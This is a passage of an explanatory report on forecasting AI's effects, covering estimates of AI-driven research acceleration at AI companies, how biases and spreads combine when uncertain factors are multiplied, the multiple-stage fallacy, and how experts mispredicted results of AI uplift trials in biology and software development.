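Meanwhile their dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast extrapolates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo had required AI to complete three-year tasks, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He now estimated that the length doubles every four months, and at that rate this judgement alone brings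 the date forward by about six months.

In August the group switched to uplift factors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate the doubling time of the coding uplift factor minus 1, and extend that trend until AI can replace the engineers.

Extrapolating growth in uplift is sensitive to small errors in early, low estimates. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The excess over 1 grew from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, the factor would be 4.3 in March 2027, whereas respondents expected 2.5. If the first estimate had been 1.5 instead of 1.3, the doubling time would be a year and the forecast would be 3.

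### Why headcount does not count one for one

Researchers working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. Economists often allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If the power were 0.5, four times as many researchers would do only twice as much useful research. Nobody has a good measurement of the power for AI research, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

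Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, separates two kinds of uplift for this reason. A serial uplift of 10 is as useful as having every researcher do everything ten times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 10 is as useful as having ten times as many researchers. Serial uplift is more useful because much research proceeds in steps. A thousand copies of an AI can test a thousand ideas at once, but they can't design an experiment that depends on a result they don't have yet.

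Researchers also need computing power ("compute") for their experiments. If a company doubles its research staff without buying more chips, each person can run half as many experiments. The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so progress usually slows if the research effort stays the same size.

### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public figures on AI's effect inside an AI company. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

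In a note of July 2026, Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise in code would mean for research as a whole. He started with the formula

research output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and discussing results. If AI multiplies code by *M* and leaves the amount of other work unchanged, output rises by *M*^*s*. With half the time spent on coding, that is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa calls this factor the researcher uplift.

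The half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| One-third | 2.0 |
| 40% | 2.3 |
| Half | 2.8 |
| 60% | 3.5 |

Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but keeps it at half throughout, so the ranges he gives are narrower than the real uncertainty.

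### Why the elasticity barely matters

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Forecasters who start from a known speed-up on coding get very different results with other elasticities. Kwa starts from the amount of code that people actually produced, which already reflects how they changed their use of time. If β is the speed-up per hour of coding, ε the elasticity and *U* the researcher uplift, then

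*M* = β^ε ÷ *U*^(ε − 1)

Setting *M* to 8 gives the following results:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At a low elasticity, researchers move time from coding to other research, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. At a high elasticity, they code nearly all day, and a modest coding speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The differences in coding speed and in time spent coding almost cancel, so the estimated speed-up of research overall is similar at either elasticity.

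They cancel because of the particular number 8. Near an elasticity of 1, Kwa finds that

change in ln *U* ≈ *s*(1 − *s*) × ((ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*) × (ε − 1)

The middle term is zero when *M* is about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. The elasticity matters again for a larger rise in code output. At 20 times the old level, the researcher uplift would be 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5, 4.5 with 1 and 6.0 with 2. The estimate may therefore depend more on the elasticity if the calculation is repeated with later figures.

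Kwa also concludes from the eightfold rise that the elasticity is at least 0.5. At an elasticity of 0, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, and at 0.3 researchers would be spending just 3.5% of their time on coding. But his conclusion assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that helps research most. Someone confident that code and ideas are strong complements could instead infer that much of the new code adds little.

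### How the uplift could be below 2

AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In METR's first trial with software developers, the ten who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise in lines by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the square root of that is 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and AI already wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters, code per person rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level, although newer models did not seem much wordier.

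Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other and code to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. People would not have written such code by hand, so Kwa built a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. This lowers the researcher uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 with the correction for wordiness.

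Researchers may also spend their time badly, for example because writing code with AI can be more fun than thinking about what to test next.

Kwa thinks these causes are unlikely to have a large enough effect, and settles on about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush points out that moderate corrections would undo the argument. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, and its square root is only 1.6.

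Rush also questions whom the eightfold figure covers. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months, and not all of them do research. If the gain were concentrated in other jobs, research would have sped up less.

The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

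### From researchers to the overall pace

A researcher uplift of 2.83 does not make AI progress 2.83 times as fast, since experiments still need compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

overall speed-up = labour speed-up^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, 2.83 becomes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the overall pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5:

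| Researcher uplift | Source of the figure | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Rush's corrections | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 |
| 2.83 | Square root of 8 | 1.77 |
| 3.5 | Needed to double the pace | 2.0 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, median answer | 2.1 |

The exponents are themselves estimates. With a labour exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would multiply the pace by about 1.5, and with 0.7 it would multiply the pace by about 2. The rule also assumes a serial uplift, meaning that AI makes each researcher faster, so its result is too high if AI mostly helps in the way extra colleagues would.

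The table helps reconcile Anthropic's statements. In April 2026, the company stated in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a document that describes a model's abilities and risks) that the overall speed-up in its progress due to AI was "well short" of a lasting doubling. It added that the speed-up was mainly in engineering, not research judgement. Anthropic has not published its method. Kwa points out that a researcher uplift above 2 is compatible with the system card's statement, because the overall speed-up would still be below 2.

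The staff's estimate fits less well. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, which under the rule implies slightly more than a doubling. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower", and an uplift below 3.5 would remove the contradiction.

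The true figure may be lower. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on without AI, which should exclude work they do only because AI has made it easy. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the work they do now, which would make their answers too high. METR also judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

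A company's models could improve quickly even if AI did none of the work, because growth in compute can also speed up progress. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 a year. Anyone who wants to confirm a progress multiplier from results therefore has to separate the effect of AI labour from the effects of everything else that changed.

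### What pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on samples of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

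Loss leaves out much of what makes models better, so this 7.1 is not a progress multiplier. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

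Loss misses much of the improvement in OpenAI's models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later training. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore understates the old pace of progress, and dividing by such a small number makes the recent change look enormous.

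The drop may also have causes other than AI labour. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and unused compute at once. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, and the previous two years lowered it by 0.044. If the total fall is spread evenly over the whole period to account for the delay, it is roughly 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the old rate instead of 7.1.

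Part of the change might not be real. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve comes from how the company measured it, though he doubts that it does.

Better data can also lower loss, but neither Kwa's formula nor Greenblatt's rule includes data as a separate input. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods increased it 3.7-fold. Researchers can use AI to improve data, but the gain doesn't necessarily grow with the amount of code they write. The test used far less compute than a leading company does, so the proportions may differ at such companies.

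### An outside assessment of Anthropic

Separating the effect of AI labour from these other causes requires information that companies rarely share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest attempt so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

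Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

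METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimates into a progress multiplier of 1.7 due to AI, which they place five months ahead of AI 2027. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier is 2^0.8 = 1.74.) They all now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of happening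 before 2029.

This large revision rests on a guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. If the share were 40%, the multiplier would be 1.3 instead of 1.7. The 1.7 is close to the 1.77 that follows from Kwa's calculation, but the two numbers have different baselines. Kwa compares researchers who have AI with researchers who have none, while METR compares the past year with a period in which researchers were already using AI. A score that rises twice as fast also doesn't necessarily reflect twice as much research, because the points on an index are not units of research.

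The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores show one similar change, in late 2025, and the company may have gained from the same technique a year later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, likewise dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024 and links it roughly to the rise of reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the acceleration, so the rate of progress can double without much help from AI.

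METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its 80% figure some weight. A forecaster could start by assuming that AI will multiply the pace of progress at a leading company by 1.2 to 2.4 in late 2026, which follows from METR's 1.3 and 3 if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A forecaster who finds the reasoning-model explanation convincing should move the lower end towards 1.

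## How do errors in the factors combine?

Every forecast described so far multiplies uncertain factors. A factor is biased if something in the forecaster's methods or evidence pushes it too high or too low. Its spread is the range of values that the evidence leaves open. Bias and spread combine by different rules when the factors are multiplied.

### Bias multiplies

If three factors are each 30% too high, their product is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times the true value. With six such factors, it is about 4.8 times. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a factor that is 30% too high offsets one that is 23% too low. But forecasters can't count on this if the same enthusiasm or caution influenced every estimate.

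Giving each factor a careful range offers little protection against errors in the same direction. Suppose each of the three factors is 30% too high and has a range from two-thirds of its central value to one and a half times it. All three ranges contain the true values. But if the forecaster treats the errors as independent, the range for the product runs from about half its central value to twice it. That central value is about 2.2 times the true value, so the range misses the truth.

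### Spread adds on a logarithmic scale

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the errors in the logarithms of three factors, with no bias in any of them. The error in the logarithm of the product is *a* + *b* + *c*, and its square is

*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + 2*ab* + 2*ac* + 2*bc*

Averaging over all the values the factors might take turns each square into a variance, the usual measure of spread, and each cross term into a covariance, which measures how far two errors move together. If σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and ρ the correlation between two errors, then

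variance of the log product = σ*a*² + σ*b*² + σ*c*² + 2(ρ*ab* σ*a* σ*b* + ρ*ac* σ*a* σ*c* + ρ*bc* σ*b* σ*c*)

Suppose each of three factors has a 90% interval from a third of its central value to three times it. If the errors are independent, the squares of the intervals' half-widths add on the logarithmic scale. The half-width therefore grows by a factor of the square root of 3, from ln 3 = 1.10 to 1.90, and the product is uncertain by a factor of e^1.90 = 6.7 either way. If the errors move together perfectly, the half-widths themselves add, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 either way.

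Even weak correlations matter in a long product, because six factors form 15 pairs and every pair adds a term:

| Correlation between each pair | Three factors | Six factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 times | 15 times |
| 0.2 | 9.5 times | 45 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times | 150 times |
| 1 | 27 times | 729 times |

Errors in forecasts about AI often have a common cause. Someone who expects rapid progress tends to choose a large share of affected tasks, fast adoption and a large gain per task. For example, Aghion and Bunel's three changes to Acemoglu's growth forecast all raised the result. Errors can also offset each other. If AI affects more tasks than expected, the extra tasks may be ones where it helps less, which would lower the average gain per task.

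Aghion and Bunel set every factor to its lowest value and then to its highest, which gives the range for perfectly correlated errors. If the errors were independent and each factor's range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined range would have about a 99.6% chance of containing the true product. The method is useful for finding the extremes, but it does not give a 90% interval when the errors are independent.

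Because the formula squares each width, the most uncertain factor accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product. Suppose one factor is uncertain by 10 times either way and two others by 1.5 times. The product is uncertain by 10.7 times, and knowing the other two factors exactly would reduce this only to 10 times. In Righetti's model, the number of science graduates is uncertain by 2 times either way and their rate of radicalisation by 10 times, so better degree statistics would barely narrow the result.

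Covariance also affects the uncertainty of an uplift factor, but with the opposite sign, because dividing one forecast by another subtracts their logarithms. Righetti's estimate of yearly risk is uncertain by a factor of about 8 in either direction without AI and 9 with it. If those errors were independent, his sevenfold uplift would be uncertain by a factor of about 22. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be uncertain by a factor of only 2, giving a range of 3.5 to 14. A forecaster therefore can't work out an interval for the uplift factor from the two published intervals alone, and has to compute the ratio within each run of the simulation.

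### Why the mean exceeds the median

If a quantity is equally likely to be a third of its central value or three times it, the two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale. The average, however, is about 1.67 times the central value, because the high outcome raises it more than the low outcome lowers it.

Forecasters often describe such quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows the usual bell curve. Its mean is

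mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so for the three independent factors σ = 1.90 ÷ 1.645 = 1.16. The mean is then e^0.67 = 1.95 times the median. If the errors move together perfectly, it is 7.4 times the median.

Forecasters therefore need to say whether a headline figure is the median or the mean. The median suits a reader who wants a figure that the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The mean suits someone weighing losses against benefits, because it includes the full size of rare, very large losses. But the mean is a poor guide to what will probably happen, since the true value has a 72% chance of being below it when the factors' errors are independent.

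### Righetti's missing deaths

Righetti's results show how easily the two get mixed. He puts the yearly risk of an epidemic without AI at 0.15% and the deaths per epidemic at 2.5 million. Multiplying these gives 3,750 deaths a year, but his simulation gives about 2,000.

Righetti assumes lognormal distributions for most quantities and gives deaths per epidemic a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. Such a lognormal has a median of 1 million, the geometric mean of the endpoints, and a mean of about 2.7 million. Righetti calls his 2.5 million a "range mean", so it corresponds to the mean. The 0.15% lies close to the middle of its own interval on a logarithmic scale, as a median would. The product of 3,750 therefore combines a median with a mean, and is neither the median nor the mean of the resulting distribution. Multiplying the two medians gives 1,500, which is much closer to the simulation.

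The rest of the gap may come from the spread. If risk and deaths per epidemic are independent, combining their stated intervals would make yearly deaths uncertain by a factor of 23 in either direction. The reported interval, 146 to 35,000, implies a factor of only about 15. The simulation may have used a narrower distribution for deaths than the summary suggests, with a slightly higher median.

Righetti calls his estimate of 2,000 deaths a year without AI "expected deaths", which normally means the mean, but elsewhere describes it as the median. The difference matters for policy. If yearly deaths follow a lognormal distribution with his reported intervals, the means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the yearly loss would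 be about $440 billion instead of $100 billion. The uplift factor would stay at about 7, because both means exceed their medians by almost the same proportion.

However, more than a third of this larger figure, the mean, depends on the most extreme 5% of outcomes, about which there is least evidence. Righetti shows that if reviewers rule out epidemics with more than 10 million deaths, the mean drops from 2.7 million to 1.7 million, while the median drops only from 1 million to about 0.9 million. Forecasters who report a mean should therefore also state the largest outcome their distribution allows.

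The same problem affects probabilities. Someone betting on whether an epidemic will happen next year should use the mean of the possible risks, which is about 0.35% for Righetti's interval, not the median of 0.15%. Mixing means and medians may also explain why he gives both 26% and 33% for the chance of operational success. His interval for people without a science degree is 10% to 70%, and a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 26% and a mean of 32%.

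### When gains and baselines are linked

Some errors come from the way a forecaster puts the factors together, and correct averages do not prevent them. For the firm with senior and junior programmers, multiplying the average baseline (2 features) by the average uplift factor (1.5) gave 3 features per head instead of the true 2.5. The general rule is

average of (baseline × uplift) = average baseline × average uplift + covariance

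Here the covariance is −0.5, because the people with the lowest baseline gain most. If the seniors had doubled their rate instead, it would be +0.5, and multiplying the averages would make the forecast too low. A negative covariance seems more common, since less skilled workers gained more in most of the trials on coding, writing and customer support. Weighting each person's uplift factor by their baseline removes the error. For this firm, the weighted factor is 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25.

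Differences between groups have a large effect on risk in Righetti's model. In his simulation, AI raises the number of people able to make a virus 11-fold. Multiplying the baseline risk of 0.15% by 11 gives 1.65%, but the simulated risk is 1.05%, even though Righetti also doubles radicalisation in the two larger groups. The simulated risk is lower because most of the newly capable people come from groups that he considers much less likely to attempt an attack.

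### Carrying a ratio to another baseline

Suppose a trial finds that AI raises a success rate from 5% to 15%. That is an uplift factor of 3, a percentage-point uplift of 10 and an odds ratio of 3.35. All three describe the trial equally well, but they give different forecasts for people with another baseline:

| Baseline | Same uplift factor | Same percentage points | Same odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
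| 0.5% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| 5% (the trial) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 90% | 40% | 59% |

At a baseline of 0.5%, the choice of measure changes the forecast sevenfold. The odds ratio can never produce a rate above 100%, but it may not stay the same from one group to another. The percentage-point increase may carry over better if AI supplies a missing piece of knowledge that most people need, while the uplift factor may do so if AI slightly improves every step of a long task.

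Righetti's scenario adds 10 percentage points to a baseline of 1%, raising it to 11%. If the trial's control group succeeded 5% of the time, the same gain would raise success to 15%, an uplift factor of only 3. Applying that factor to the 1% baseline would give 3%, not 11%. A real control group may well differ from a forecast's baseline. The control group in the 2025 laboratory trial succeeded 6.6% of the time, though at different tasks.

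### Counting an effect twice

AI can raise several factors at once, and multiplying those gains is correct only if each covers a separate part of the effect. Righetti's example about perseverance shows how this can go wrong.

He imagines ten people willing to spend a month on a difficult project, two of whom would keep going for three months. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets everyone make three attempts within a month, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5, an uplift factor of 2.8.

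That factor already includes the faster work. A forecaster who also multiplied by 3, because people now work three times as fast, would predict 15 successes from ten people. The mistake is harder to notice when the result is possible. One of Righetti's reviewers worried about such a "double-dip", and another found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to estimate separately. His rate of radicalisation carries a similar risk because it counts only people who put in at least a month of effort. If AI keeps people from giving up, it could raise both that rate and the rate of laboratory success.

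### Chains of cautious probabilities

Multiplying many factors can also produce an estimate that is too low. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance was 74% in prediction markets.

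Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that can produce such a result:

- Forecasters multiply the chance of each stage as it looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already succeeded.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome that skip some of the stages.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The first mistake can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a tenth of the people attempting a project are very able and pass each of three steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate for each step is 18%, so multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.6%. But half of the people who pass the first step are very able, so 50% of that group passes the second step, and 82% of those who remain pass the third. The true success rate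 is 0.18 × 0.50 × 0.82 = 7.4%, about 13 times as high. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 laboratory trial, where 6.6% of the control group completed all three core tasks but the product of the separate success rates was 1.2%.

Righetti warned his reviewers about this fallacy and advised them to give graduates who had already succeeded in the laboratory a higher chance of operational success. His own figure for graduates is still half his figure for people with doctorates. Suppose the few graduates and others who succeed without AI are as capable as people with doctorates, while those who succeed only with AI keep the lower figure. The baseline risk then rises from 0.17% to 0.23%, the risk with AI rises from 1.4% to 1.5%, and the uplift factor falls from 8 to 6.5. Conditioning too little on earlier success can therefore make a baseline too low and an uplift factor too high.

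Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies, and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he saw only one plausible route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and then revise one's beliefs far enough. But he defended the method, noting that businesses routinely use it to estimate, fairly accurately, how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Businesses have an advantage over forecasters of unprecedented events, though, because they can measure each rate among the people who actually reached that step.

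A more recent dispute is about whether it is enough to say that each estimate is conditional on the earlier ones. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog split the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI into five stages and gave them chances of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He said that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that people can say this and still fail to change their view of the world enough. He also pointed to routes to disaster outside the five stages. Modestly higher chances of 95%, 45%, 45%, 55% and 90% would multiply to 9.5%, though this doesn't show which set of numbers is right.

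Harms also shows that cautious probabilities can push a forecast too high. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year, implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Extinction requires a failure in only one of those years, so small overestimates of the yearly risk add up. Splitting a forecast into stages is therefore not a fallacy in itself. The direction of the error depends on whether the outcome requires every step to succeed or only one to fail.

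### The Fermi paradox and point estimates

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading it can be to multiply single best guesses. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that our galaxy holds many civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

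Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

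Multiplying the best guesses gave the correct mean of 100 civilisations, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is only about 9, and a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of the mean. A few low draws among the nine factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues used two sets of ranges. One came from randomly recombining the values that other researchers had published for each factor, and the other from their own reading of the science:

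| Calculation | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, best guesses | 100 | – | almost zero |
| Invented case, simulated | 100 | about 9 | 21% |
| Published values recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Their own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

Using its own ranges for the factors, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" finds a mean number of civilizations that suggests a crowded galaxy but a median that suggests an empty one. Most of the uncertainty comes from how often life arises, which the paper models with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone is still 41%.

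That enormous spread is a judgement, and someone who thinks life cannot be so rare would get a different answer. The recombined values are a useful check because they don't depend on that judgement, and they still give a 30% chance. Both calculations treat the factors as independent. Sandberg and colleagues tested two ways events in space could link the factors and found only a modest effect.

Forecasts of AI's impact involve much less uncertainty than estimates about the origin of life, but a single figure can mislead in the same way when a decision depends on a threshold. Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year without AI. If the true value follows a lognormal distribution with his interval, there is about a one in six chance that it exceeds a threshold of 10,000.

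## Which factors are usually overstated?

Forecasters have most clearly overstated the uplift factor for existing AI. The evidence is thin, because detecting a bias requires forecasts recorded before the results are known. People recorded such forecasts for two of the trials described above, the laboratory trial with novices and METR's first trial with software developers.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

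Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices to complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual completion rates were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

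The forecast of the baseline was therefore about 1.8 times too high. The two forecasts imply an uplift factor of 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25, but the trial found 0.79, so the implied factor was about 2.8 times too high. The forecast for the AI group was 5.2 times too high, which is the product of the two errors before rounding.

The counts behind these ratios are very small. Hong and colleagues recorded five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With two more successes in the AI group, the measured factor would have been 1.18 and the forecast only 1.9 times too high. Hong and colleagues' model of all five tasks, which uses more data, gives a factor of 1.32 for the core tasks, making the forecast 1.7 times too high.

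Chance could explain the error in either factor alone. With five successes among 76 people, the true baseline could be from about 3% to 14%, which includes the 12% forecast. The interval for the uplift factor, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecast of 2.25. But chance is a poor explanation for the error in the product. The forecast success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were four.

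The groups of forecasters went wrong in different places:

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Uplift factor | Baseline too high by | Uplift factor too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 4.6 times | 1.7 times |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | | |

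The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. Yet the virologists' forecasts implied the most accurate uplift factor. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do unaided, perhaps because the tasks are routine for experts like them. Someone who expects novices to succeed without AI has less reason to expect AI to help much.

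The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but when Parry and colleagues resampled the data, superforecasters still gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

### How the result changed their estimates of risk

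The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues count 26 forecasters who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised them, although they write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

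This is a small revision for people whose forecast of novices' success with AI had been five times too high. It fits their answers to another question, which asked them to suppose that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without in a repeat of the trial. That fivefold uplift in the laboratory raised their median estimate of the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of 2.3. The risk of an outbreak also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which don't depend on what novices can do. If these forecasters are right, multiplying the whole baseline risk by 5 would give a result about twice as high as it should be.

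### Forecasts of METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues collected predictions from the 16 developers in their trial, from 34 economists and from 54 machine-learning experts. The two groups of experts received a detailed description of the trial and were offered up to $50 for an accurate answer, or up to $100 in about a third of cases. Every group expected AI to save time, whereas tasks took 19% longer:

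| Who predicted | Predicted change in time | Uplift factor | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | −24% | 1.32 | 1.6 times |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 | 1.9 times |
| Economists | −39% | 1.64 | 2.0 times |
| Result | +19% | 0.84 | |

Chance explains much less of this error than of the error in the laboratory trial. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, where tasks took 2% longer with AI, the economists' uplift factor would have been 1.7 times too high and the developers' 1.3 times too high.

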